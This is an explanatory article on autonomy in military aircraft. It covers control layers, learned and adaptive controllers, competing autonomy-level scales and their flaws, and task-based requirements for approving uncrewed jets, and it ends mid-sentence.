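# Requirements and Metrics for Autonomy in Military Aviation, and How They Constrain Intelligent Control

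## Autonomy, intelligent control and approval to fly

Autonomy in military aviation is the capacity of an aircraft to carry out flying or combat tasks without a person directing each step. It ranges from the autopilot, which dates from 1912, to uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. Before a military aircraft flies with its own software in charge, several authorities check that software against requirements, which are statements of what the system must or must never do. Each requirement needs a metric, a measured quantity with a threshold. For example, authorities can't check whether an aircraft stays clear of the ground until someone sets a distance, a set of conditions and a tolerable rate of failure.

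Most flight controllers consist of equations and tables that engineers wrote and can analyse. Since the 1990s, researchers have also built intelligent controllers, whose behaviour comes from training, from a search modelled on evolution, or from many simple agents interacting. These are difficult to approve because people often cannot tell from the internals why a controller acts as it does (opacity), and because it may do things nobody specified (emergent behaviour). How much these problems matter depends a good deal on which part of the aircraft the controller runs.

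### One aircraft, layer by layer

The FQ-44A Fury, made by the American company Anduril, is one of two uncrewed jets that the US Air Force is buying as Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which are meant to accompany crewed fighters. On 15 July 2026 a prototype fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (Primary Ignition, 2026), an article for investors, reports that Anduril's software received the target data and a human operator then authorised the shot. To reach the point of firing, an aircraft needs several controllers working at once, each receiving commands from the one above.

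The lowest level of control is the inner loop, which holds the aircraft's pitch, roll and yaw angles, together called its attitude. Many times a second, it compares the measured angles and rotation rates with the commanded ones and moves the control surfaces to reduce the difference. If a gust lifts the left wing, the loop brings it down again. In gain scheduling, a common design, engineers work out how strongly the surfaces should respond to an error at various speeds and altitudes and store the results in a table, and the flight computer interpolates between them. In another design, dynamic inversion, the computer uses a mathematical model of the aircraft to calculate the surface deflection that would produce the desired motion.

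The outer loop follows a path. It receives a line between two waypoints, with an altitude and a speed, and turns any deviation into an attitude command. If the aircraft is 200 metres to the right of its track, the outer loop commands a left bank and the inner loop carries it out.

The National Academies' *Control Technologies*, a chapter from 2000 on research for uncrewed aircraft, puts both loops in a single layer beneath a vehicle-management layer. The upper layer runs the phases of flight in order, from taxi to landing, monitors the aircraft's health and handles contingencies such as a failed sensor. Designers at the time wrote this layer as "if-then-else" rules, one contingency after another, and relied on experts to think of the contingencies. The committee wanted research into ways of proving that such rules cover every case and that no combination of states produces an undesired result.

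The mission layer sits above this and chooses routes, tactics and the use of sensors, such as which side to approach a target from or when to turn on the radar. People did most of this work in 2000, and the committee thought a revolution unlikely within two decades. That was a fair forecast, but those two decades have passed. The US Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* reports that mission software from two companies, RTX Collins and Shield AI, has begun "semi-autonomous" flight tests on the programme's two jets.

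The team layer assigns targets among several aircraft, keeps them apart and determines what the rest do when one is lost. The National Academies count this as part of mission management. It deserves separate treatment because a group's behaviour may not be visible in the software of any single member. Their chapter describes the group as a dynamic network in which each aircraft is a node that can fail, measurements can be corrupted and jamming can cut the links. It also quotes a workshop's view that the existing mathematics breaks down on such problems.

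The US Air Force now buys the upper and lower layers separately. Its slide deck *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025) assigns flight autonomy (the primary flight functions) to the maker of the airframe and mission autonomy (the tactical functions) to a separate software supplier. A government-owned interface standard connects the two. They are separate enough that a prototype Fury switched from Shield AI's mission software to Anduril's mid-flight, which the Air Force's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* lists among the standard's milestones. Production aircraft were coming off Anduril's line in July 2026, but in late September the service had not yet chosen its supplier of mission software, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones*.

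Separating mission software from flight software makes approval easier because tactics can change without a new review of whether the aircraft flies safely. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* promises quick updates to mission software "without impacting airworthiness". The US Air Force slides speak only of minimising the impact. This more careful wording is probably right, since mission software still tells the aircraft where to go. If it commands a descent into a hillside, the separation helps only if the flight software rejects the command.

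### Automatic, autonomous, intelligent

War on the Rocks uses the loosest definition of autonomy, a machine's ability to perform a task without human input, a definition that includes a car's anti-lock brakes. Aerospace writers usually define it more narrowly. Frost, Goebel and Celaya, in *A Briefing on Metrics and Risks for Autonomous Decision-Making in Aerospace Applications*, borrow a distinction from Bruce Clough, who wrote on autonomy for uncrewed aircraft: an automatic system executes its plan exactly as programmed, while an autonomous one can decide on actions without outside influence. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports a similar contrast from an analyst, who describes automatic systems as rigid and repeatable, with the same inputs yielding the same outputs. Her example is an autopilot, which cannot fly itself around a thunderstorm.

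Antsaklis, in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, defines autonomy without the sharp line. A system *S* is autonomous with respect to a set of goals *G* under a set of uncertainties *U* if it can achieve every goal in *G* in the presence of every uncertainty in *U*, without external intervention. By this definition the autopilot is autonomous, with short lists of goals (hold heading, speed and altitude) and uncertainties (gusts, air pockets). An aircraft that reroutes around the storm has longer lists. Autonomy is therefore a matter of degree, and engineers have proposed several scales for grading it.

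Under this definition, anyone who calls the Fury autonomous must also say at which tasks and in what conditions. A well-written requirement for autonomy likewise specifies the tasks and conditions.

The definition of autonomy deliberately doesn't specify how a system reaches its goals. Antsaklis writes that "autonomy is the goal and intelligent means is one way to achieve it". For example, an uncrewed aircraft can fly a long reconnaissance route and land using only conventional control laws, without any learning.

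Much of the control literature blurs the distinction between intelligence and autonomy. In *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026) define intelligence as a general capability to reason, plan and learn, and autonomy as the ability to generate one's own purposes without outside instruction, but then say they will use the words interchangeably, as others do. Their definition of autonomy also fits military aircraft badly, because no air force wants a jet that sets its own purposes. In the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics definition, quoted by Frost and colleagues, the system pursues a goal "as assigned by human operators".

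The blurring matters when someone has to approve the aircraft to fly. Evidence that a controller learns quickly does not show that it will do its job. Frost and colleagues leave measures of intelligence out of their survey of metrics because such measures cannot predict whether a system will achieve its goals.

### What makes a controller intelligent

An intelligent controller gets its behaviour from learning, evolution, fuzzy rules or the interaction of simple agents, rather than from explicitly designed control laws alone. Neural networks are the most common kind in flight-control research. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure changes until the outputs are close to what the designers want. Neural networks are appealing because a large enough one can approximate almost any smooth relationship, including ones that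 engineers cannot write down.

Emami and colleagues show where the network goes with a simple model of an aircraft:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

The state *x* contains the speeds, angles and turn rates, and ẋ is how fast they are changing. The command *u* goes to the controls, *f* describes how the aircraft moves by itself, and *g* describes how strongly the controls act on it. Engineers know *f* and *g* imperfectly, and after battle damage they may hardly know them at all. In indirect control, a network estimates *f* and *g*, and a conventional formula uses the estimates to compute *u*. In direct control, the network produces the command itself by estimating g⁻¹(ẋ_d − f), the command that would produce the desired motion ẋ_d. The indirect form lets a reviewer inspect at least the formula, though a bad estimate will still produce a bad command.

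Reinforcement learning trains such networks by trial and error. The program tries actions, usually in simulation, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to increase its expected total reward. Many versions use a pair of networks, an "actor" that issues commands and a "critic" that estimates future reward. *Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems* (Emami, Castaldi and Banazadeh, 2022) describes controllers that their designers built entirely in simulation and then moved to a real application. The designers write the reward and the simulator, and the program learns the manoeuvres through training.

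Fuzzy controllers use graded rules, such as "if the descent is rather fast, raise the nose somewhat", which generally come from human experts. Evolutionary methods score a population of candidate controllers and vary the best to make new ones. In a swarm, each aircraft follows a few local rules, such as keeping its distance from its neighbours and matching their heading, and the group's overall pattern emerges from these interactions. These methods differ in how easily a reviewer can understand them. A reviewer can read both fuzzy rules and swarm rules, but can't learn much from a swarm rule about how fifty aircraft following it will behave, and can learn almost nothing directly from a neural network's weights.

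A second division, between frozen and online-adaptive controllers, applies to all of these methods and is probably more important for approval than the first. A learned controller can be written as u = π(x; θ), where π is the rule that turns a state x into a command u, and θ is the controller's weights. In a frozen controller, θ never changes after installation, so the testers test the same controller that flies. In an online-adaptive controller, θ keeps changing during flight, typically in response to the difference between commanded and achieved motion.

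Designers let θ change so that the controller can cope with damage and unexpected conditions. Antsaklis rates a fixed feedback controller low on autonomy because it tolerates only limited changes in the aircraft, and an adaptive one higher because it tolerates more. But an adaptive controller changes in flight, so an hour after takeoff it is no longer the controller that was approved. NASA and Boeing flew both pre-trained and adapting networks on a modified F-15 between 1999 and 2008, and Emami and colleagues list unpredictable behaviour in unexpected flight and fault conditions among the concerns raised by that work.

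### Deterministic, and still hard to predict

A controller is deterministic if the same input and internal state always give the same output. It is probabilistic if it draws its output from a distribution, so that two runs of an identical situation can differ. Reinforcement learning often uses random actions during training to find out what works, but designers can switch off the randomness before they install the trained network. The frozen network is then deterministic, because it computes a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple functions.

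The network therefore passes the same-inputs-same-outputs test for a merely automatic system, which suggests that the test sorts machines poorly. Repeatability means only that a case already tried will give the same output again. Predicting the output for an untried case requires knowing the shape of the function between the test points. If a control law is linear in 20 inputs, 20 well-chosen tests determine it everywhere, but no similarly small set of tests does this for a network. Dividing each of 20 inputs into ten levels gives 10²⁰ combinations, and a computer checking a million of them a second would need about three million years. Even that grid is coarse, and the network may behave unexpectedly between its points.

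Flight makes this harder because each command changes the aircraft's state and therefore the next input, so a small error can grow. Gusts and sensor noise also differ from one flight to the next, so even a deterministic controller produces results that engineers can describe only statistically. Antsaklis allows for this by letting a goal include a probability, such as a 95% probability of stability. Randomness therefore need not be the reviewer's main worry, since a random element with a well-measured distribution may be easier to accept than a deterministic function when nobody knows how its output varies with its input.

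### Who approves what

Verification checks that a system meets its written requirements, while validation checks that those requirements are right for its use. Military flight-control specifications, for example, contain rules on handling qualities and pilot comfort, which the National Academies point out lose their purpose when no pilot is aboard. An uncrewed jet could meet all of these rules, and so pass verification, even if the specification left out requirements that matter for an aircraft flying nearer the limits of its actuators and of a light, flexible airframe.

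The same chapter warns that repeated design and testing in a simulator will surely reduce the error in the simulator, but whether it reduces the error in flight depends on how faithful the model is. This warning applies especially to learned controllers. If designers train and verify a controller in the same simulator, a single flaw in the model can spoil both the training and the test that should have caught the flaw.

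Airworthiness is an authority's finding that an aircraft design is safe to fly within stated limits. The authority examines the structure, engines, flight controls and any software that could cause a crash. It does not assess tactics, so an aircraft that performs poorly in combat may still be airworthy.

A test organisation decides only whether a particular aircraft, with particular software, may fly a particular test on a given day. It can limit speed, altitude and airspace, and require a means of taking over or ending the flight. Under these limits, it may reasonably approve a test flight of software that nobody would field.

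The commander decides whether to send a fielded aircraft on a particular mission and accepts the remaining risk. In June 2026 the Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI leaves commanders "in charge of every decision". Bloomberg's report, which NDTV carried, also revealed a revised targeting doctrine that describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* adds that the doctrine acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas in relying on AI alone.

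Weapons reviewers, including lawyers and senior officials, ask whether the aircraft may select and attack targets, and under whose judgement. In the United States they work from Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reported in June that the White House had ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) notes that a weapon's category depends on both what it can do and what its users permit it to do. The same software can therefore face a different review if a human has to confirm each target.

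A controller can have one of these permissions without the others. For example, learned tactics software might be allowed to fly on a test range, layered on top of flight software that the airworthiness authority has already accepted, but not to release a weapon. Which requirements, then, can engineers show that an intelligent controller meets, and in which layer of the aircraft can they show it?

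## Scales that grade how autonomous an aircraft is

If engineers agreed on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 10, a contract could specify a 6 and testers could check whether a vehicle met it. In 2003, the US Army needed levels like these to specify the uncrewed vehicles of its Future Combat Systems programme. *Autonomy Level Specification for Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles*, by Huang, Messina and Albus of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, describes the workshop that set out to define them. Some participants also wanted a way for the government to evaluate the autonomy that contractors were offering.

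Engineers are still proposing new scales. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025) sets out six levels, partly modelled on those for cars and aircraft, and extends the idea to swarms and ground stations. The vocabulary hasn't settled either. The Royal Australian Air Force's Air and Space Power Centre (2025) complained in December that people still treat "automation" and "autonomy" as synonyms.

A grade can serve as a requirement only if two competent testers would give the same aircraft the same grade and the grade reflects something the buyer cares about. The existing scales meet both conditions rather poorly.

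### Autonomous Control Levels

The best-known scale for military aircraft comes from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Bruce Clough, an engineer there, explained it in his 2002 paper *Metrics, Schmetrics! How The Heck Do You Determine A UAV's Autonomy Anyway?* People kept asking his group how autonomous a given uncrewed aerial vehicle (UAV) was. By his account, the group dismissed the question until it was ordered to develop national metrics.

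The group's answer was the Autonomous Control Levels, a chart with eleven rows, from 0 (a remotely piloted vehicle) to 10 (a fully autonomous one). The four columns follow the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot and theorist, used to describe combat. Observing means sensing the aircraft's own condition and its surroundings. Orienting covers analysis and coordination, such as diagnosing a fault or estimating where an enemy is heading. Deciding covers planning, and the last column gives what the aircraft or its group can accomplish, including how close to other aircraft it can fly. Three of the rows, paraphrased, show how the demands grow:

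| | Level 1: preplanned mission | Level 4: adapts to faults and events | Level 8: understands the battlespace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Mission data loaded before takeoff; flight and navigation sensors | Data that friendly aircraft send | Own inferences about what nearby friends and enemies intend |
| Orient | Self-tests before and after flight; status reports | Diagnoses faults in flight and compensates for most of them | Infers enemy tactics; recognises targets |
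| Decide | Follows preprogrammed mission and abort plans | Replans its own path when events require it | Plans tactics with the group; chooses targets of opportunity |
| Act | Needs miles of separation from other aircraft | Carries out a plan that people assign; needs hundreds of yards of separation | Group achieves a strategic goal with minimal supervision |

If an enemy radar switches on beside the planned route, a level 1 aircraft flies past it unless somebody programmed an abort for that case. A level 4 aircraft computes a path around the radar and continues its assigned plan. At level 8, a group of aircraft works out what the radar is probably protecting, divides the work and may attack the radar as a target of opportunity.

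The chart describes where research was heading quite well, but it works less well as a requirement. An aircraft might observe at level 6 and decide at level 2, so reducing the four columns to one number requires a rule. Using the lowest level hides the good sensors, and using an average hides the poor planner. Levels 5 to 9 all describe groups, so a lone aircraft has no obvious place between 4 and 10, however well it plans. Some of the wording is also too vague to test. Level 4 requires compensation for "most" failures, but doesn't list the failures or specify how well the aircraft must fly afterwards.

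Young, Yetter and Guynn, NASA researchers planning high-altitude science flights, report in *System Analysis Applied to Autonomy* that their programme found the Air Force levels "too many and too nuanced" and adopted its own scale from 0 to 5. The scale is based mainly on hands-on time, the percentage of a pilot's time that the aircraft needs to fly a mission safely. The nominal figure is 100% at level 0 (a radio-controlled aeroplane), 80% at level 1 (a basic autopilot), 50% at level 2, 20% at level 3 and under 5% at level 4. Level 5 is for groups of aircraft that together need no more than one operator's full attention.

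Hands-on time is easy to measure with a stopwatch. At level 3, a ten-hour flight requires about two hours of the pilot's attention. But the count leaves out sensor and payload operators, so a designer could raise an aircraft's grade by moving work from the pilot to them. A level 5 grade also doesn't guarantee level 4 abilities, because aircraft in a level 5 group need only reach level 3 individually.

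### Three axes instead of a ladder

The participants in the 2003 workshop could not agree on how to define autonomy. One proposed definition was having free will. They did agree that a washing machine should not rate highly, although it completes its cycle without help, because its task and surroundings are so simple. A measure of autonomy therefore has to account for the machine's task and surroundings, as well as how little help it needs.

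Huang and colleagues included a sketch with three axes: the difficulty of the mission, the difficulty of the environment, and the inverse of the operator's workload. They said it was not a consensus view. A system's marks on the axes form the corners of a triangle. After 17 workshops, the idea had become the core of a framework, which Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) published as *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* for a working group of government agencies and contractors. By then the group had renamed its central concept from "levels of autonomy" to "contextual autonomous capability". The new name is clumsy but more accurate, because the grade applies to a machine in a particular setting.

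The first axis, mission complexity, covers tasking, collaboration, planning and situation awareness. A tester might count the subtasks in a mission, the other units the aircraft must coordinate with, and the times it must replan. For the second axis, environmental difficulty, NIST briefing slides give sample metrics for a high score, such as adapting to extreme terrain and climate and to many obstacles. The slides also list independence from the operator's communication link under this axis, but that overlaps with the third axis, human independence, so one ability can count toward both scores. The 2007 framework has a section on such overlaps.

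The 2003 participants suggested two ratios for measuring human independence, vehicles per operator and person-hours per flight hour. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, keeping one remotely piloted aircraft on station around the clock takes about 200 people. If each works 40 hours a week, that makes 8,000 person-hours for 168 hours on station, or about 48 person-hours per flight hour. NASA's hands-on time for the same aircraft could never exceed 100% of one pilot's time, or one person-hour per flight hour. Both figures are defensible, but they differ by a factor of nearly fifty because they count different people.

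The NIST group intended each mark to apply to a specific task. In one of its examples, with invented marks, a ground vehicle gets a 5 for mobility, a 3 for reconnaissance and a 4 for communication, and a team of vehicles gets a separate mark for a joint task such as driving in convoy. Some participants preferred named modes of operation to numbers, because the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 4 to 5. Others replied that soldiers relate better to numbers. The participants leaned towards having both, with a detailed specification for engineers and a simple scale up to 10 for commanders. That compromise is sensible as long as contracts don't replace the detailed specification with the simple scale.

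### Scoring a drone and a missile

Comparing a large reconnaissance drone with an older cruise missile shows how much depends on the choice of scale. The drone takes off, follows a route at an altitude of about 18 kilometres and lands by itself. The JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, describes drones in service as highly automated, on a course set beforehand or changed by an operator on the ground. The missile flies low along a stored route, checks its position against stored terrain maps, and cannot receive messages after launch.

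On the Air Force chart, the missile is level 1 because it executes a preplanned mission. The drone is level 2, called "changeable mission", because it monitors its own health and accepts a new plan from the ground. The NIST framework has no official scores for either machine, so the scores below are rough judgements out of ten. The drone scores higher for its mission because it manages sensors and changes task in flight. The missile scores higher for its environment, because it must avoid hillsides in defended airspace, and for needing no human help after launch.

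| Scale | Drone | Missile | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Control Levels | 2 | 1 | Drone |
| NIST mission complexity | 6 | 3 | Drone |
| NIST environmental difficulty | 2 | 6 | Missile |
| NIST human independence | 3 | 9 | Missile |
| Average of the three NIST axes | 3.7 | 6.0 | Missile |

Combining the three NIST axes into a single number requires choosing weights. If mission complexity has weight *w* and the other two axes share the rest equally, the drone scores 6*w* + 2.5(1 − *w*) and the missile scores 3*w* + 7.5(1 − *w*). The drone scores higher only when *w* is above 0.625, and the properties of the two machines don't determine whether *w* should be that high.

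Different marks would move that threshold, but the two scales would still disagree about whether contact with people should raise or lower a score. The Air Force chart counts it as a capability, and places the drone above the missile partly because people can send the drone a new plan. On the human-independence axis, the drone loses marks for using that link because contact counts as a need for help. A contractor told to maximise human independence could therefore improve the score by removing the operator's stop button.

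The scores also depend on when the tester starts counting human work. People may spend many hours preparing a missile's route. If the tester counts that work and cuts the missile's independence score from 9 to 2, the two machines tie on the average. On NASA's scale, the missile's hands-on time is zero, which belongs at level 4. But a level 4 aircraft turns a broad objective into tasks, and the missile only follows stored tasks.

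eVTOL News, which covers electric aircraft, carries an argument for dropping complexity altogether and asking only whether a user supervises the machine. Supervision here means being both able and willing to intervene. This is a clean test, and by it the missile operates autonomously while the supervised drone does not. But the answer then depends on what the user chooses to do on the day, and no manufacturer can deliver that.

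### The case against levels

The strongest official criticism of levels of autonomy came from *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by a task force of the Defense Science Board, which gives independent advice to the US Secretary of Defense. The task force reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of these levels and found them "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process" and in some respects counter-productive. It nevertheless thought the Pentagon was using too little autonomy, which it blamed on poor design, rushed deployment and operators' lack of trust, among other things.

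The task force's main objection was that levels direct attention to the computer, although the result depends on how the computer and its operator work together. It also thought levels wrongly imply that machine intelligence comes in discrete steps, and that designers can build a class of vehicle to operate at one level for an entire mission. The drone shows why the last assumption fails, because no single level fits every phase of its mission. During takeoff and transit, it flies itself while a pilot watches. Over the target area, it circles while people choose where to point the camera and interpret the pictures. If the link fails, the aircraft has to determine when to return to base.

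Jeffrey Caton, writing for the US Army War College, also treats autonomy as something that varies with context and mission rather than as a fixed property of a system. The US Air Force has similarly described a "flexible autonomy" in which control of a task, or even of an entire vehicle, passes back and forth between airman and machine as circumstances change, so the system has no fixed level of autonomy.

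The board proposed a reference framework with three parts. Designers first consider which decisions fall to each echelon, the vehicle's operator or the commander above, and how much of each the computer takes on. They then go through the mission's timeline, because the division of work may change from phase to phase. Finally, they set out the design's trade-offs. For example, a route planner tuned to find the shortest path may leave too little fuel for a detour. The task force also recommended that each service start an open software project separating autonomy from the vehicle, much as the Air Force now buys mission software separately from the airframe.

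The criticism applies to the Air Force chart more than to the NIST framework. NIST had an axis for the human's part from the beginning, and participants in its 2003 work had suggested that human and robot involvement should not be treated as shares that add up to one. The 2007 framework has a section on nominal and instantaneous levels, so it allows for a grade that changes in mid-mission. In practice, though, the board was probably right, because a programme manager who receives a triangle and a page of context will tend to remember the number.

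The alternative helps a designer allocate work, but it contains no threshold that a tester could check. The task force seems to have recognised this, because it separately asked the Pentagon to develop new ways to test autonomous systems.

War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* makes a related case for abandoning a single scale. It separates the human's command relationship to the machine, the machine's complexity, and the type of decision the machine takes over. Most scales omit the type of decision, though it can matter more than the other two. Phalanx, an automatic gun that shoots down incoming rockets and shells, reacts too fast for a person to aim it. Land-based versions recorded more than 100 intercepts in Iraq by 2010, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Autonomy Question*, and Pentagon policy approved such supervised systems for defending manned installations.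 Much of the case for permitting them rests on what they protect, which a scale of independence doesn't measure.

### Grading functions one at a time

Some researchers have tried to improve grading by making it more detailed. The Mitchell Institute, an American air power think tank, offered a framework that grades functions separately. Its *Beyond Pixie Dust* (2022) argues that existing schemes are insufficient because the Pentagon's categories of uncrewed aircraft do not address autonomy and NIST's levels do not specifically address aircraft. The framework separates core functions, the control and navigation that an aircraft needs to fly without direct human control, from mission functions. An aircraft can therefore rate highly for flying itself and low for tactics, and the two grades need not be averaged. The Air Force's new contracts make a similar division between flight autonomy and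 mission autonomy.

The framework also distinguishes behaviours, which are observable actions or outcomes, from the "auto-features" that carry them out and the functions, which are the underlying technologies. If the behaviour is holding position beside a crewed fighter, the auto-feature might be automatic station-keeping, and the functions might include measuring distance and exchanging data. This distinction helps in writing requirements, because a tester can check the behaviour (so many metres, in such turbulence, for so many minutes) without needing to know how the software achieves it.

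The institute's definition of autonomy weakens this a little, because it requires a system to direct itself "in an adaptive manner", which the institute says implies some element of machine learning. Antsaklis's definition works better for a requirement because it leaves the means open. If a conventional controller and a neural network hold position equally well, a buyer has no reason to call one less autonomous than the other.

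Grading by function answers the objection that no aircraft works at one level throughout, but it answers the objection about collaboration less well. A high grade for navigation and a low one for tactics do not show whether one operator can manage four such aircraft when two need a decision at the same moment. A buyer would have to specify and test that for the crew and the aircraft together.

### Grading what the aircraft does

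Another approach is to grade autonomy by observing the system's behaviour instead of examining its design. Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, points out that designers assign levels during development, and that the system may exceed or fall short of its stated level in service. A measure based on behaviour alone would also be valuable to an observer who meets an unknown drone and has no access to its goals or software.

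Earlier formulas do not meet this need, as Pittman's review of them shows. One, from Antsaklis, is L = M_g × M_u, the product of a measure of the goals and a measure of the uncertainties. The tester has to know the goals, and the product loses information, since 2 × 6 and 4 × 3 give the same level. Another, by Meakin in 2021, rises with the share of changes in the environment that the system handles without its supervisor:

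(N_e − N_s) / N_e

Here N_e is the number of changes and N_s is the number of interactions with the supervisor. With 200 changes and 10 interactions, the share is 95%. The measure is simple and useful, but it also reaches 100% when the supervisor doesn't interact because they have fallen asleep.

Pittman's own measure compares the machine with a person. The observer starts with a table of human actions for the manoeuvre in question and writes the typical human performance as a sequence, H. The observer then records the machine's actions as a second sequence, O, and computes

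L = ε(H, O)

where ε is the edit distance, in its usual form the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Suppose a human pilot would climb, turn left, level off and turn right, and the drone climbs, turns right, levels off and turns left. Two substitutions make the sequences match, so the distance is 2. Pittman maps scores from 2.0 to 2.9 to level 2 of a five-level scale borrowed from the car industry, and treats the result as a minimum, because observation cannot establish a maximum.

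The proposal rates a machine as more autonomous the more its behaviour differs from a human's. Its weakness is that the formula measures how unlike a human the machine is, not how independent it is of one. A drone with a jammed rudder would score highly because it flies unlike any human pilot, while a controller trained to imitate fighter pilots perfectly would score zero, even with no human controlling the aircraft over the link.

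The procedure is also poorly suited to reviewing learned controllers. It records an observed action only if the table contains a human equivalent, a limit Pittman acknowledges, so it discards any manoeuvre that no human would fly. Those are the manoeuvres a reviewer would most want to see. The score also tends to grow with the length of the flight. A hundred actions with ten differences give a distance of 10, well above the highest value in the table, because the expression does not divide by the length.

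Pittman presents this as a theoretical framework and reports no trial on any aircraft. The general idea seems sound, since a requirement must at some point connect with the aircraft's observable behaviour. But a tester would learn more by comparing that behaviour with the assigned task than with how a human would do the task.

### What a level can put into a contract

A carefully written level of autonomy can specify, for each function and each phase of the mission, whether the aircraft or a person does the work, or whether one proposes and the other approves. For example, a contract can state that "After ten minutes without a link, the aircraft returns to base with no human input." Testers can check this by cutting the link, and a commander can use it to work out how many operators to bring. The proven capabilities that the Defense Science Board thought the services were neglecting are mostly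 of this sort: automatic takeoff and landing, following waypoints, planning a path, and returning to base when communications fail.

The allocation does not establish that the aircraft does its share safely. Two drones with identical allocations would have the same level on every scale described here, even if one got home in 999 of 1,000 link failures and the other in only 900. The second would be a hundred times as likely to be lost when its link failed. The people who developed the scales knew that performance was a separate matter. The 2003 workshop listed mission success rate, precision and response time as things that autonomy metrics "might also include", and the 2007 NIST framework discusses system performance under the heading of a "hidden" fourth axis. Including performance in the level wouldn't help much, because a better grade could then mean either that the aircraft does more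 or that it does the same things more reliably.

Young and colleagues use a factor for the consequences of a failure that is separate from their autonomy levels. The factor is 0 if the aircraft returns to base, 2 if it crashes in an unpopulated area and 100 if it crashes into a city. An aircraft at any level could have any of these outcomes.

Levels can also influence the choice of controller unintentionally. NASA's level 3 lists adaptive control techniques among its sample characteristics, and level 3 of the Air Force chart requires compensation for most control failures, with adaptive inner-loop control as the suggested means. A contract that just requires level 3 therefore encourages designers to use controllers that change in flight, which are among the hardest to approve. If the buyer's real concern is battle damage, the contract could instead require the aircraft to hold its altitude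 within a stated band, at a stated speed, with one elevator jammed. Either a conventional controller with a spare control surface or a neural network might pass that test. Requirements of this kind, and the task standards that supply their numbers, take more work to write than a level does, but a tester can fail an aircraft for not meeting them.

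## Requirements for what an autonomous aircraft must and must not do

Engineers already write requirements task by task for piloted military aircraft, in standards for handling qualities (how easily and precisely a pilot can fly the aircraft). The US Army's helicopter standard, ADS-33E-PRF, uses set manoeuvres called mission task elements. Young (2007), in *Feasibility of Turing-Style Tests for Autonomous Aerial Vehicle “Intelligence”*, lists nineteen of them, including the hover, the slope landing, the slalom and the sidestep. Ideally, pilots also fly several of these in poor visibility and with failed systems.

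Each manoeuvre has a desired tolerance and a looser one called adequate. In the hover, for example, desired performance means staying within about one metre of a point on the ground, and adequate performance means staying within about two. The test pilot rates the aircraft on the Cooper-Harper scale, from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control), according to the tolerance achieved and the effort needed to achieve it. Ratings of 1 to 3 correspond to Level 1, the best of three handling-qualities levels.

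Effort matters because it shows how much the pilot has in reserve. Two helicopters might both stay within a metre of their target position, but a pilot who is working hard at the controls has little attention left for a gust or a radio call. Software doesn't exert effort in this sense, so a tester needs a substitute measure. Johnson and Bershadsky, in *Benchmarking of UAV Guidance Systems in Nap of the Earth (NOE) Flight*, suggest dividing the aircraft's speeds and accelerations by their maximum allowable values. A controller that holds its position using 30% of the allowable acceleration has more in reserve than one using 95%.

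### From task performance to supervision

*Concept for an Aeronautical Design Standard (ADS)* (Preston, 2020) applies the handling-qualities approach to autonomy. The tester runs a series of Autonomous Task Elements, each with an objective, a description and performance standards. The results give the risk, defined as the probability that the system will fail to meet the limits for the operation. This risk determines how much autonomy is acceptable for the task, and therefore how much supervision the aircraft needs.

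An element for refuelling in flight might look like this, with invented numbers:

- **Objective:** Take fuel from a tanker without endangering it.
- **Description:** Start 15 metres behind the drogue, the basket at the end of the tanker's hose, and put the refuelling probe into it, by day and night and in light turbulence.
- **Performance standards:** Make contact within two attempts, at a closing speed of 0.5 to 1.5 metres per second, without striking the hose.

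Suppose an operation allows an aircraft to refuel unsupervised if it fails no more than once in 1,000 tries, and under a supervisor with an abort button if it fails no more than once in 50. An aircraft that failed 4 times in 400 tries, or once in 100, would need the supervisor.

A buyer using the autonomy scales chooses a level and looks for an aircraft that matches it. In Preston's method, testing determines the level, and the same aircraft can need a supervisor for refuelling but not for cruising. This is an improvement, but it relies on supervision reducing the risk. The US Air Force lists poorer performance by people who are "out of the loop" among the known problems of automation. If the probe can miss the basket and hit the hose within a second, a supervisor who takes two seconds to react can't prevent it. The limit for supervised operation should therefore be based on trials that include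 the supervisor.

Success rates for individual tasks alone also don't establish the success rate for a whole mission. If task failures are independent, an aircraft that completes each of ten tasks 99% of the time completes all ten only about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰).

US naval aviation chose refuelling as its test case. At a summit in June 2021, officials from the armed services, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration met manufacturers and academics to discuss an uncrewed aircraft whose neural network locates the drogue from camera images. Costello and Adams (2023) explain in *A Framework for Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Systems* that current certification standards rely on a human with overall responsibility for the aircraft, and that the criteria generally assume deterministic behaviour. Participants at the summit assumed that nobody would supervise the aircraft. A NASA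 study in 2006 and the Navy's X-47B in 2015 had already shown that uncrewed aircraft could take on fuel with limited human help. But both programmes flew under interim clearances, not standing approvals, and had to take several extra steps to reduce the risk.

### What the metrics leave out

**Mission success.** Young, a NASA engineer who also worked on the hands-on-time scale, proposed a "fly-off" in which software and human operators fly the same missions with the same aircraft, in simulation or in flight. Each mission *k* receives a success score *S_k*, such as the share of a search area that the aircraft covered. Averaging over *N_M* missions gives

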